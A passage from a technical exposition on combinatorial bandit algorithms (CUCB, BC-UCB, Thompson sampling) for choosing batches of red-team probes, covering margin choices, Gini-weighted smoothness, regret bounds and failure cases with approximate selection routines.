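Many evaluators would therefore want narrower margins than the theorem uses. Chen and colleagues work out how far the proof allows this. They write the margin as $\sqrt{y/(2N_j)}$, where the standard choice is $y = 3 \ln t$, and show that the loss from faulty margins is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 2t\, e^{-y}.$$

With $y = 3 \ln t$ the terms are $2/t^2$, and their sum never exceeds 3.3. The sum stays finite for any multiple of $\ln t$ above 2. Chen and colleagues also consider $y = 2 \ln t + \ln \ln t$, which makes the sum grow, but only as slowly as $\ln \ln T$. With this choice, a margin of 0.1 in round 1,000 takes about 787 runs instead of 1,036. That is about a quarter fewer, but it doesn't change what is possible with a few dozen runs per probe.

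With $y = \ln t$, 345 runs would be enough, but every term of the sum would be 2, so the bound on the loss would grow in proportion to $T$ and the theorem would no longer guarantee anything. The algorithm may still do well, because the proof adds the probabilities of many errors that largely overlap.

A simpler approach is to multiply the standard margin by a constant, which Sarıtaç and Tekin (2017) call κ in *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandit with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*. With κ = 0.1, the margin shrinks to 0.1 after about ten runs, and with κ = 0 the evaluator uses the observed rates without a margin. Sarıtaç and Tekin tested values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 on a coverage problem built from film ratings, where the algorithm recommends 16 of 200 films to attract as many users as possible. Regret rose with κ, and with κ = 0 the algorithm had almost no further regret after the first 300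 rounds.

Their setting was unusually favourable to small margins, however. Users could hear about a film by word of mouth, so the algorithm had a 5% chance of observing each user's response to a film that it had not recommended. Every estimate kept improving whatever the algorithm chose. Sarıtaç and Tekin prove that regret then stays below a constant for any κ, including 0, but they also note that the same greedy rule has high regret in an ordinary bandit problem. A red-team evaluator gets no verdict on a probe without running it. (Even in the favourable setting, the constant is large. With a 5% chance of observation, its first term alone equals the worst possible loss for about 87,000 rounds.)

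*Efficient Learning in Large-Scale Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2014) describes the trade-off for a related algorithm, whose margin also has an adjustable multiplier. The algorithm may settle on a wrong answer if the multiplier is too small, and it explores too much and learns slowly if the multiplier is too large.

Both drawbacks can be substantial. Suppose an evaluator runs one probe per round and has run an old probe 1,000 times, with a failure rate of 0.15. It then adds a new probe and runs it ten times. If the new probe's true failure probability is 0.2, there is an 11% chance that none of those runs exposes a failure. In that case, with κ = 0.1, the new probe's raised estimate is about 0.10 and the old one's is 0.16, so the evaluator goes back to the old probe. The new probe's margin widens so slowly that the evaluator won't try it again for more than three million rounds. Over that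 time, it misses about 50 failures in every 1,000 rounds.

With the full margin, the evaluator would keep running the new probe and soon discover that it is better. But most new probes may be worse than the best old one. If the new probe's failure probability is only 0.05, the evaluator with the full margin would run it about 260 times before returning to the old one, and miss about 26 failures. With κ = 0.1 and a typical result, it would stop soon after the first ten runs and miss only one or two. An evaluator with many weak probes and a short budget could reasonably accept the risk of losing a good one. Over a long enough evaluation, though, it would expect to miss more failures by losing good probes than by running weak ones for longer.

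The evaluator can limit this risk by reserving one place in each batch for a probe chosen at random. In a library of 30, each probe then gets about 33 extra runs per 1,000 rounds, however poor its early results were. With a batch of ten, greedy selection fills the other nine places. If the estimates are accurate, those nine probes are worth at least 61% of the best batch of ten, by the argument in the previous section, compared with 65% for a full greedy batch.

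Another way to get narrower margins is to base them on the observed variance, as Merlis and Mannor do. Thompson sampling instead replaces the margin with a random draw from the evaluator's current beliefs.

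## Why nonlinear rewards make large batches harder to learn

The guarantee for CUCB limits the regret of a round to how much the raised estimates overvalue the batch. With the additive count, this is the sum of the estimation errors. With coverage, the effect of an error also depends on how much the probes overlap. A regret bound requires a limit on this effect that holds for every batch, and the choice of limit determines how fast the bound grows with the batch size $K$.

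### The steepest slope

The simplest limit comes from the reward's steepest slope, which is the most that the reward can change per unit of change in one probability. *Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* uses a condition of this kind. When every probe in the batch runs, the condition requires a constant $B$ such that

$$|r(A; p) - r(A; p')| \;\le\; B \sum_{j \in A} |p_j - p'_j|$$

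for every batch $A$ and any two sets of probabilities $p$ and $p'$. The additive count has $B = 1$. For coverage of a single type with weight 1, the slope with respect to $p_j$ is

$$\prod_{k \in A,\, k \ne j} (1 - p_k),$$

the chance that every other probe in the batch misses the type. This slope approaches 1 when the other probes rarely expose the type, so coverage also has $B = 1$.

The analysis therefore gives the same regret bound, of order $KL \ln T/\Delta$, for coverage and for the additive count. Kveton and colleagues proved that this rate is the best possible for additive rewards. It seems too loose for coverage, because the estimated coverage of one type by ten probes can exceed the true value by at most 1, however wrong the probes' individual estimates are.

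Suppose a batch has ten probes and each estimated probability is too high by 0.1. The condition allows the estimate of the batch's value to be off by as much as 1. The actual error depends on how rare failures are, because coverage rises steeply with the probabilities only when they are small. If every true probability is 0.5, the estimated coverage is 0.9999 instead of 0.9990, an error of less than 0.001. If every true probability is 0.01, the estimated coverage is 0.69 instead of 0.10, an error of 0.59.

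But rare failures are also the easiest to estimate accurately. After 100 runs, the standard error of an observed failure rate is 0.05 if the true probability is 0.5, and only 0.01 if it is 0.01. The older analysis multiplies the steepest slope by the largest error, even though the two occur at different probabilities.

Merlis and Mannor illustrate this with two rewards that have the same maximum slope of 10. One rises from 0 to 1 as a probe's failure probability goes from 0 to 0.1, and the other as it goes from 0.5 to 0.6. A verdict's variance is 0.0475 at the midpoint of the first range and 0.2475 at the midpoint of the second, so an evaluator needs about five times as many runs to learn the second reward equally well.

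### Weighting the slopes by uncertainty

Merlis and Mannor replace the steepest slope with a measure that they call *Gini-weighted smoothness*. A reward $f$ has smoothness $\gamma_g$ if, for every batch and all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j \in A} p_j (1 - p_j) \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_j}\right)^2} \;\le\; \gamma_g.$$

The weight $p_j(1-p_j)$ is the variance of a verdict that is either 0 or 1. The name comes from the Gini impurity, which has the same form and measures how mixed a group is. The definition also requires every slope to be between 0 and an upper limit, $\gamma_\infty$, which has the same role as $B$.

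For coverage of one type by $K$ probes that all have probability $x$, each slope is $(1-x)^{K-1}$. The quantity under the square root is then

$$K x (1-x) \cdot (1-x)^{2K-2} = K x (1-x)^{2K-1}.$$

For the additive count, every slope is 1 and the same quantity is $Kx(1-x)$. A batch of ten gives these values:

| Probability $x$ | Slope of coverage | Weighted sum, coverage | Weighted sum, additive count |
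|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.914 | 0.083 | 0.099 |
| 0.05 | 0.630 | 0.189 | 0.475 |
| 0.2 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 2.5 |

The coverage column peaks at $x = 1/(2K)$, where it equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2K}\right)^{2K-1}.$$

This is 0.25 for a single probe and 0.189 for ten, and it falls towards $1/(2e)$, about 0.184, as the batch grows. The additive count peaks at $K/4$, when $x = 1/2$, so its peak grows in proportion to the batch size.

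With unequal probabilities, the weighted sum still has a bound that doesn't depend on batch size. Merlis and Mannor give $\gamma_g = 1/\sqrt{e}$ for coverage of one type, so $\gamma_g^2$ is about 0.37. The exact maximum of the weighted sum is 1/4, which one probe with probability 1/2 reaches if the others never expose anything. This limit comes from the variance of the outcome "type exposed or not". If the probes are independent, that variance splits into a part due to each probe alone and parts due to combinations of probes. The weighted sum is the total of the single-probe parts, so it can't exceed the whole variance, which is at most 1/4 for a yes-or-no outcome.

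The same argument gives $\gamma_g^2 \le 1/4$ for other rewards, such as the chance of at least one failure or the chance that at least two probes expose a type. The additive count has no such limit because the variance of a sum of $K$ independent verdicts can be as large as $K/4$.

A nonlinear reward can still be as hard as the additive count. Merlis and Mannor give the example of a logistic reward,

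$$\frac{1}{1 + C e^{-\sum_{j \in A} p_j}},$$

which climbs from near 0 to near 1 as the expected number of failures passes $\ln C$. For a fixed $C$, its smoothness is $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{1 + \ln C}$, with no dependence on $K$. But suppose the evaluator wants the score to change when half of the batch fails, and so sets $\ln C = K/2$. If all the probabilities are 0.5, every slope is 1/4 and the weighted sum is $K/64$, which grows with the batch. A reward is hard to learn in large batches if it responds strongly to many probabilities near 0.5 at once.

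### Margins based on variance

To benefit from the smaller variance of rare failures, the algorithm also needs margins that shrink with the variance. CUCB's margin is the same for a probe that has never exposed anything as for one that works half the time. Merlis and Mannor's algorithm, BC-UCB, runs every probe at least once and then uses the raised estimate

$$U_{ij} = \min\left\{1,\; \hat p_{ij} + \sqrt{\frac{6 \hat V_{ij} \ln t}{N_j}} + \frac{9 \ln t}{N_j}\right\},$$

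where $\hat V_{ij}$ is the observed variance of the verdicts. For verdicts of 0 or 1 this is simply $\hat p_{ij}(1 - \hat p_{ij})$. Everything else works as in CUCB, including the use of an approximate selection routine.

The square-root term is never larger than CUCB's margin, and equals it when the observed rate is 0.5. The last term protects against an observed variance that is too low. For example, a probe with a failure probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of exposing no failures in its first 100 runs. If that happens, its observed variance is 0, and without the last term it would have no margin. Both terms come from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance to bound the error of an average.

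### Where the factor K goes

As with CUCB, the proof has to limit how much the raised estimates overvalue the batch. With high probability, each raised estimate exceeds the true probability by at most

$$4\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_j}} + \frac{34 \ln t}{N_j}.$$

The second part shrinks faster as runs accumulate, so the first matters most for small gaps. Take a single failure type and write $g_j$ for the slope with respect to $p_j$. If the slopes stayed constant, the first part would overvalue the batch by at most

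$$4\sqrt{3} \sum_{j \in A} \left(g_j \sqrt{p_j (1-p_j)}\right) \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_j}} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{3}\;\gamma_g \sqrt{\sum_{j \in A} \frac{\ln t}{N_j}}.$$

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds a sum of products by the product of two square roots of sums of squares. $\gamma_g$ bounds one of these roots. The slopes change between the true probabilities and the raised estimates, and accounting for this multiplies the constant by $3\sqrt{2}$.

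If all $K$ probes in the batch have had $N$ runs, the overvaluation is of order $\gamma_g \sqrt{K \ln T / N}$. The steepest slope would give $K\sqrt{\ln T/N}$. The evaluator can choose a batch with gap Δ only while the overvaluation is at least Δ, so each probe can be in this position for at most about $\gamma_g^2 K \ln T/\Delta^2$ runs. Every bad round uses up $K$ of those runs. With $L$ probes, there are at most about $\gamma_g^2 L \ln T/\Delta^2$ bad rounds, and each costs Δ. The regret is therefore of order

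$$\frac{\gamma_g^2 L \ln T}{\Delta}.$$

The additive count has $\gamma_g^2 = K/4$, which restores the old rate of $KL \ln T/\Delta$. For coverage the factor $K$ is gone.

In practice some probes in a batch have had many runs and others few. The proof deals with this by sorting them into levels, each with a run threshold one-fifth of the one before. About $\ln K/\ln 5$ levels are enough, and they add a factor of order $\ln^2 K$ to the bound. If $W$ is the total weight of the failure types and $\Delta_j$ is the smallest positive gap of any batch that contains probe $j$, the main term of the bound on α-regret is

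$$8640\, \gamma_g^2\, W^2 \left\lceil \frac{\ln K}{1.61} \right\rceil^2 \ln T \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{1}{\Delta_j}.$$

The rounded-up logarithm is squared, which gives 4 for a batch of ten, 9 for a hundred and 25 for a thousand. Merlis and Mannor suspect that this factor is a by-product of the proof. They also derive a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on the gaps, with the main term

$$2\sqrt{8640}\;\gamma_g W \left\lceil \frac{\ln K}{1.61} \right\rceil \sqrt{L T \ln T}.$$

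Both expressions contain the total weight of the failure types but not their number. Splitting a type into finer ones and dividing its weight among them raises only a smaller term, which doesn't grow with $T$.

### The matching lower bound

To show that no algorithm can remove more than the factor $K$, Merlis and Mannor construct a coverage problem that amounts to an ordinary bandit problem. The library has $K-1$ probes that never expose anything, and every permitted batch contains all of them plus one other probe. That other probe exposes either every failure type or none. The best choice for that probe exposes them all with probability 1/2, and the other choices do so with slightly lower probability.

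The evaluator is choosing among $L - K + 1$ single probes, each with a reward of either 0 or $W$. By the classical bound for ordinary bandits, the regret of any algorithm that does reasonably well on all problems must eventually grow at least as fast as

$$\frac{W^2 (L-K)}{4\Delta} \ln T.$$

A second version, with the gap chosen to suit the number of rounds, gives a worst-case regret of at least $\frac{W}{20}\sqrt{(L-K+1)T}$, or $WT/20$ if that is smaller. Apart from constants and logarithms, these rates match the upper bounds. Assuming independent probes wouldn't lower the rates, because only one probe in each batch is random. Independence between failure types could lower them, but Merlis and Mannor leave that case open.

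Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, extended the lower bound from one hard coverage problem to almost any smooth reward that depends only on the failure probabilities in the batch. This condition excludes rewards that favour particular probes for other reasons. If a reward gave one probe such a large bonus that it always belonged in the best batch, the evaluator would have less to learn.

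Their construction generalises the earlier ones. A set of common probes appears in every batch, and each remaining probe appears in only one. With no common probes, the construction becomes the disjoint-groups problem that Kveton and colleagues used for additive rewards, and with $K-1$ common probes it becomes the coverage problem above. Within each batch, a single random draw decides the verdicts of all the probes that aren't common. Those probes succeed and fail together as far as their probabilities allow, so the evaluator learns little more from running several of them than from running one.

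For every reward that never falls when a probability rises, the result is a lower bound of order $\gamma_g^2 L \ln T/\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors. (One of those factors can be as large as $K$ if some probabilities are exponentially close to 0 or 1, but Merlis and Mannor don't expect this in practice.) The same measure therefore sets both the upper and the lower bound:

| Reward | Largest $\gamma_g^2$ | Upper bound, order | Lower bound, order |
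|---|---|---|---|
| Additive count | $K/4$ | $KL \ln T/\Delta$ | $KL \ln T/\Delta$ |
| Coverage, total weight $W$ | 1/4 for each type | $W^2 L \ln^2\! K \,\ln T/\Delta$ | $W^2 L \ln T/\Delta$ |

### If the evaluator can combine probes freely

These lower bounds depend on restrictions that few red-team evaluators face. In the hard coverage problem, the evaluator has to fill nine of the ten places in each batch with probes that never expose a failure. Suppose the library has 100 probes and there is one failure type, with weight 1. Nine probes never expose it, 90 expose it with probability 0.4, and one exposes it with probability 0.5. Under the restriction, an evaluator who never finds the best probe loses 0.1 per round.

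An evaluator free to choose any probes would drop the nine useless ones. Ten probes that each have probability 0.4 expose the type in 99.40% of rounds, and replacing one of them with the best probe raises this to 99.50%. Never finding the best probe therefore reduces the expected reward by about 0.001 per round, a hundredth of the loss under the restriction.

Merlis and Mannor say they could prove their lower bounds only because the algorithm had to handle any collection of permitted batches. They cite earlier results for coverage rewards, where the bounds are much better when the algorithm can choose batches freely, and leave open whether their technique could extend those results to other rewards.

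Free choice doesn't make every library easy. Vial and colleagues proved a worst-case rate of $\sqrt{LT}$ for lists that stop at the first failure, even when the evaluator can choose any $K$ probes. In their hardest cases, failures are too rare to overlap much, so every place in the batch matters. The evaluator also sees most of the verdicts, so full per-probe feedback would add little information. Free choice helps most when the library has many strong probes, and a well-defended target may leave the evaluator with few.

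### Removing the remaining logarithms

In *Batch-Size Independent Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reduced the factor $\ln^2 K$ for BC-UCB to $\ln K$ by counting the bad rounds more tightly. They also extended the method to batches in which some probes may not run. Their condition weights the effect of each probability by the chance that the probe runs, as well as by its variance. For an evaluator who stops at the first failure, the factor $K$ in the earlier bound becomes $\ln K$. They report that their algorithms had around 20% less regret than earlier ones in several applications.

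If the probes are independent, another of Liu and colleagues' algorithms, SESCB, removes $K$ from the main term. It calculates one margin for the whole batch instead of one for each probe, because independent errors partly cancel when the evaluator combines them. Searching through every batch's margin could be very slow, so for coverage, Liu and colleagues adjust the margin to make the total score submodular. This adjustment allows greedy selection and at most doubles the regret bound.

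This improvement has limits at red-team scale. The bound's main term is of order $L \ln T/\Delta$, but another term of order $KL/\Delta$ remains. For a batch of ten, ignoring constants, the main term is larger only when $\ln T$ exceeds 10, after about 22,000 rounds. The algorithm also requires a constant that grows as failures become rarer. Liu and colleagues give a value of about 10.8 if all probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and their formula gives about 72 if the lower limit is 0.001. Independence is also a poor assumption for a library with near-duplicates.

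### Wider margins at realistic budgets

BC-UCB's advantage in theory comes from its square-root term, but at realistic budgets the last term dominates. Take a probe with an observed failure rate of 0.01 after 100 runs. In round 1,000, its margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 0.0099 \times 6.91}{100}} + \frac{9 \times 6.91}{100} = 0.064 + 0.622 = 0.686.$$

CUCB's margin is 0.322, less than half as wide. How many runs BC-UCB needs before its margin becomes the narrower one depends on the observed rate:

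| Observed failure rate | Runs needed in round 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 373 |
| 0.01 | 581 |
| 0.1 | 2,331 |
| 0.3 | 53,500 |
| 0.5 | Never |

A probe can have run at most 1,000 times by round 1,000, so BC-UCB's margin can be narrower only for probes with an observed rate below about 0.04 or above about 0.96.

With 100 probes in batches of ten, an even split gives each probe 100 runs after 1,000 batches. Under BC-UCB, every probe with an observed rate of 15% or more would then have a raised estimate of 1, so a probe that works 15% of the time would get the same estimate as one that always works. Under CUCB, only probes with an observed rate of 68% or more would have a raised estimate of 1.

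The four-probe library shows how wider margins can reduce the number of types exposed. In the worked example of round 1,000, BC-UCB would give P3 a margin of 0.96 instead of CUCB's 0.325. P3 then appears certain to expose both types, so exact search puts it in the batch. If the observed rates stay the same, BC-UCB keeps P3 in the batch for about 150 rounds, until P2's raised estimate for type 2 overtakes P3's. As a result, BC-UCB exposes about 40 fewer types than always running P1 and P2 would, while CUCB exposes only about four fewer before it returns to that pair.

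The comparison reverses over a long evaluation of rare failures. In round 100,000, reaching a margin of 0.01 for a probe with an observed rate of 0.01 takes about 23,000 runs with BC-UCB and about 173,000 with CUCB, which is more runs than there have been rounds.

### The size of the bound

The worst-case bound is also far too large to predict the regret of a short evaluation. With $L = 100$, $K = 10$, $W = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the rounded-up logarithm is 2 and the main term is

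$$2\sqrt{8640} \times 0.607 \times 2 \times \sqrt{100 \times 1{,}000 \times 6.91} \approx 187{,}000.$$

A batch can cover a total weight of at most 1 per round, so regret over 1,000 rounds can't exceed 1,000. The main term of the published upper bound doesn't fall below $T$ until about 93 million rounds, and the full bound doesn't until about 120 million rounds, or 1.2 billion probe runs. The next term in the formula is negative for an evaluation this short because the derivation assumes a larger $T$. The lower bound for the same library size is about 15, so the theorems only place the best algorithm's worst-case regret between 15 and 1,000.

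For a batch of ten, the older analysis even gives a smaller number. CUCB's margin is the same for every failure type, so with a total weight of 1 the counting argument by Kveton and colleagues carries over from the additive count to coverage. Its main term is $47\sqrt{KLT \ln T}$, or about 124,000 here. Both bounds are multiples of $\sqrt{LT \ln T}$, so it is enough to compare the multipliers:

| Batch size | CUCB, steepest slope | BC-UCB, Gini-weighted smoothness |
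|---|---|---|
| 10 | 149 | 226 |
| 25 | 235 | 226 |
| 50 | 332 | 338 |
| 100 | 470 | 338 |
| 1,000 | 1,486 | 564 |

The newer bound is consistently smaller only for batches of 52 or more. Its constants are loose, so this doesn't mean that CUCB has less regret with smaller batches. But the theorem alone gives an evaluator with batches of ten no reason to switch to BC-UCB.

### How the cost grows

The constants are too large for the rates to predict a result, but an evaluator can still use the rates to compare plans. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret for coverage is $W\sqrt{LT}$, so the average loss per round is $W\sqrt{L/T}$. Doubling the library therefore doubles the number of rounds needed to keep the same worst-case average loss. Dropping near-duplicates before the evaluation starts reduces that number in proportion to the library's size.

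The effect of batch size depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. For a fixed number of rounds, larger batches barely change the worst-case regret for coverage. But if the budget is fixed, larger batches mean fewer rounds. The table below divides the worst-case loss by the largest possible reward, which is $W$ per round for coverage and $K$ per round for the additive count. It assumes 100 probes and 10,000 runs:

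| Batch size | Rounds | Coverage, $\sqrt{L/T}$ | Additive count, $\sqrt{L/(KT)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

With a coverage reward, larger batches are harder to learn from on the same budget because each round uses more runs but has no more reward at stake. In the hard coverage problem, an extreme case, only one run per round is informative, so a batch of 50 wastes 49 runs.

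Smaller batches have a drawback too, because even the best batch of five may cover much less than the best batch of 20. If reviewers can return verdicts quickly, an evaluator could begin with small batches while the estimates are poor and move to larger ones later.

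## Thompson sampling can fail with an approximate routine

*Thompson sampling* does not use the margins that CUCB and BC-UCB rely on, which are very wide on a realistic budget. The evaluator keeps a belief about each probe's failure probability, draws one random value from each belief, and runs the batch that looks best under those values. A probe with few runs has a wide belief, so some of its draws are high and the evaluator keeps running it. In experiments, this often works better than optimistic estimates, but the standard proof requires a selection routine that always finds the best batch.

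### One round of Thompson sampling

The version for batches, as analysed by Wang and Chen (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, uses Beta distributions as beliefs. A Beta distribution covers the values between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and it gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. Every belief starts as Beta(1, 1), which makes all values equally likely. In each round, the evaluator does the following:

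1. For each probe $j$ and failure type $i$, draw a value $\theta_{ij}$ from Beta($a_{ij}$, $b_{ij}$).
2. Pass the drawn values to the selection routine.
3. Run the batch that the routine returns.
4. For each probe in the batch and each type, add 1 to $a_{ij}$ if the probe exposed the type and 1 to $b_{ij}$ if it didn't.

In the worked example of round 1,000 from the section on optimistic estimates, the beliefs would be much narrower than CUCB's margins:

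| Probe | Runs | Belief about its main type | Standard deviation | CUCB margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 600 | Beta(541, 61) | 0.012 | 0.131 |
| P2 | 900 | Beta(721, 181) | 0.013 | 0.107 |
| P3 | 98 | Beta(50, 50), for both types | 0.050 | 0.325 |
| P4 | 400 | Beta(341, 61) | 0.018 | 0.161 |

With exact search, the evaluator would run the best pair, P1 and P2, in about 99% of rounds. In the other 1%, P4's draw would be higher than P1's. CUCB would run P4 instead of P1 for the next 77 rounds.

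An evaluator gives up on a probe more slowly with narrow beliefs than with narrow margins. In the earlier example, an evaluator using a tenth of CUCB's margin saw ten harmless runs of a new probe and then dropped it for more than three million rounds. Under Thompson sampling, the belief about that probe after the same ten runs is Beta(1, 11), and its draw still beats the old probe's in about one round in six.

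Wang and Chen tested the method on spanning trees and shortest paths, two problems with fast exact routines. The method had less regret than CUCB, even when they narrowed CUCB's margins so far that its guarantee no longer held. Unlike CUCB, it works with rewards that can fall when a probability rises. For most rewards, though, their proof requires the probes to be independent.

Their regret bound also has a constant term that grows exponentially with the size of the best batch, and they show by example that this is unavoidable. Suppose the evaluator can run either one probe that is always worth 0.5 or a batch of ten probes that is worth 1 only if all ten expose a failure. All ten always do, but the evaluator doesn't know this. It chooses the batch only if ten uniform draws multiply to at least 0.5, which happens about once in 270 million rounds. A coverage reward tends to have the opposite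 effect, because a single high draw is enough to make an untested batch look good.

### A routine that doesn't need the best probe

The results above assume exact selection. Wang and Chen also constructed a problem in which Thompson sampling fails with an approximate routine. In this problem, the evaluator runs one probe per round from a library of three, with failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.82 and 0.7. The routine may return any probe worth at least 0.8 times the best, so the benchmark for α-regret is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Probe 2 is above the benchmark by 0.10, and probe 3 is below it by 0.02.

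The routine always checks probe 3 first, then probe 2, and returns the first one whose value is at least 0.8 times the highest value the routine received. If neither qualifies, it returns probe 1. Given the true probabilities, it would always return probe 2, which is a good result.

In the first round all three beliefs are uniform. The routine returns probe 3 with probability 0.47, probe 2 with probability 0.32 and probe 1 with probability 0.21. If it doesn't return probe 1, the evaluator learns about one of the other two, and the belief about probe 1 stays uniform.

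Probe 1 can be selected later only if probe 2's draw is below 0.8 times probe 1's draw, and therefore below 0.8. This gets less likely as the evaluator learns that probe 2's true value is 0.82. If probe 1 is still untested, its chance of selection is about 1% per round once probe 2 has run 100 times, 0.04% after 1,000 runs and practically zero after 10,000.

By then the draws for probes 2 and 3 are always close to 0.82 and 0.7, and only the draw for probe 1, the best probe, still varies. If that draw is below 0.875, then 0.7 is at least 0.8 times the highest draw, and the routine returns probe 3, the worst. If it is above 0.875, the routine returns probe 2, the second best. The evaluator never gets another verdict on probe 1, so its belief about that probe stays the same.

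With a uniform belief, the evaluator runs probe 3 in 87.5% of rounds and probe 2 in 12.5%. The α-regret per round is

$$0.875 \times 0.02 - 0.125 \times 0.10 = 0.005,$$

and it grows in proportion to $T$. (Wang and Chen get 0.0035 because they allow for small errors in the draws.)

Their proof counts only evaluations in which probe 1 never runs. These have a positive probability, which is all the proof asks for, but a very small one. While probe 2 goes from 100 to 200 runs, about 800 rounds pass, and the chance of never selecting probe 1 in that time is well below 1%. A typical evaluation will include a few runs of probe 1 before its belief freezes, and the α-regret then depends on what those runs found:

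| Runs of probe 1 before its belief freezes | Share of rounds with probe 3 | α-regret per 1,000 rounds | The same, ignoring surpluses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 5 | 17.5 |
| One, harmless | 98.4% | 18 | 19.7 |
| One, a failure | 76.6% | −8 | 15.3 |
| Ten, with nine failures | 59.2% | −29 | 11.8 |

The last two rows have negative α-regret because rounds with probe 2 more than make up for rounds with probe 3. The proof leaves such evaluations out of its average, so it is less conclusive than it looks. Under the stricter definition in *When Combinatorial Thompson Sampling meets Approximation Regret*, which doesn't let surpluses cancel losses, regret always grows in proportion to $T$, because the evaluator runs probe 3 in a fixed share of rounds forever, whatever the frozen belief is. Even in the last row, the evaluator exposes 0.75 failures per round, while the same routine would expose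 0.82 with the true probabilities.

### The missing inequality

CUCB with the same routine would also never run probe 1, as long as probe 2's raised estimate stayed above 0.8. Because probe 1 is untested, its raised estimate stays at 1, so probes 2 and 3 need raised estimates of at least 0.8 to qualify. Probe 3 qualifies only while its margin is at least 0.1. If the observed rates equal the true ones, CUCB will have run probe 3 about 1,700 times by round 100,000, and those runs will have found 35 fewer failures than the benchmark. Thompson sampling with a uniform belief about probe 1 would run probe 3 in 87,500 of those rounds and find 1,750 fewer failures than the benchmark.

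The optimism argument for CUCB begins with the fact that the best batch is worth at least as much under the raised estimates as it really is. A random draw can be too low, so this step isn't available for Thompson sampling. Without it, the limit on the α-regret of a round has two parts, as Kong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Hardness Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Greedy Oracle*, point out:

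$$\alpha\, r(A^*; p) - r(A_t; p) \;\le\; \alpha\,\bigl[r(A^*; p) - r(A^*; \theta)\bigr] + \bigl[r(A_t; \theta) - r(A_t; p)\bigr].$$

The second bracket is the error in the value of the batch that the evaluator runs, and it shrinks as verdicts arrive. The first bracket is the error in the value of the best batch. It shrinks only if the evaluator runs the probes in that batch, and an approximate routine may never return them.

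An exact routine avoids this problem. Once the beliefs about the other probes are accurate, it selects the best probe whenever that probe's draw is close to its true value, and the new verdict makes such draws more likely. In the three-probe problem, however, the approximate routine returns probe 2 when the draw for probe 1 is 0.9.

### Greedy selection

Few evaluators would use a routine like this. With three probes, anyone can take the highest draw, and Wang and Chen designed the order of checks to make Thompson sampling fail. Whether it works with greedy selection matters more for coverage.

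Kong and colleagues proved that it does, but that learning can be slow. They measure *greedy regret*, the reward lost against the batch that greedy selection would choose if it had the true probabilities. This is at least as demanding as α-regret, because the greedy batch is always worth at least α times the best. Their hard example is another library of four probes with batches of two:

| Probe | Chance of exposing type 1 | Chance of exposing type 2 | Total |
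|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Q2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Q3 | 0.3 | 0.2 − Δ | 0.5 − Δ |
| Q4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Here Δ is how far Q3's total falls below Q2's, and it is at most 0.04. With the true probabilities, greedy selection picks Q2 and then Q1, for a coverage of 0.892. The best pair is Q1 and Q4, with 0.97. But if the draws give Q3 a slightly higher total than Q2, greedy selection starts with Q3, and no pair that includes Q3 covers more than 0.884.

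To tell Q3 from Q2, the evaluator needs about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ runs of Q3. In an ordinary bandit problem each of those runs would cost Δ, and the total would be of order $\ln T/\Delta$. In this library each run costs at least 0.008, however small Δ is, so greedy regret is of order

$$\frac{\ln T}{\Delta^2}.$$

Reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies this by 100, but would multiply the ordinary rate by only 10.

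The proof of this lower bound uses Gaussian rather than Beta beliefs and assumes every run returns its exact average instead of a verdict of 0 or 1. Kong and colleagues also prove an upper bound for Beta beliefs that has the same rate on this library. This upper bound also applies to α-regret, so greedy selection can't produce the permanent losses of the three-probe problem. But it grows with the square of the number of failure types a probe can expose, and has a constant term that grows exponentially with that number. An evaluator with six types might accept this, but for a scheme with hundreds of types the bound is too large to be useful.

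### Routines built from exact steps

The slow rate comes from the benchmark. In the library above, the best pair covers 0.97, so with α = $1 - 1/e$ the benchmark for α-regret is only 0.61. Every pair covers at least 0.80, so no choice of pairs could produce any α-regret.

*When Combinatorial Thompson Sampling meets Approximation Regret* proves that α-regret returns to order $\ln T/\Delta$, where Δ is again the smallest positive gap below the benchmark, if the routine meets a condition called REDUCE2EXACT. The condition has three parts:

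- The routine solves a series of smaller problems exactly, where each problem may depend on the answers to earlier ones, and then builds the batch from the answers.
- Under the true probabilities, the batch's gap is at most a weighted sum of the losses in the smaller problems.
- Errors in the probabilities affect each smaller problem only through probes that the evaluator actually runs, and by no more than a constant times the size of the error.

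Greedy selection qualifies because each step chooses exactly the probe that adds the most to the batch so far. Let $\delta_k$ be the loss at step $k$, which is how much less the chosen probe really adds than the best available one would. Repeating the proof of the greedy guarantee with these losses included gives

$$\alpha r^* - r(A) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{K-k} \delta_k.$$

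If every $\delta_k$ is 0, this is the usual guarantee. Otherwise, a small mistake at one step can put the batch only slightly below the benchmark. Choosing Q3 before Q2 is a mistake of size Δ at the first of two steps, so it adds at most Δ/2 to the α-gap. The same mistake can put the batch much further below the greedy batch, because it changes which probe comes next. The evaluator still needs many runs to correct a tiny mistake, but each of those runs adds little α-regret, which removes one Δ from the denominator.

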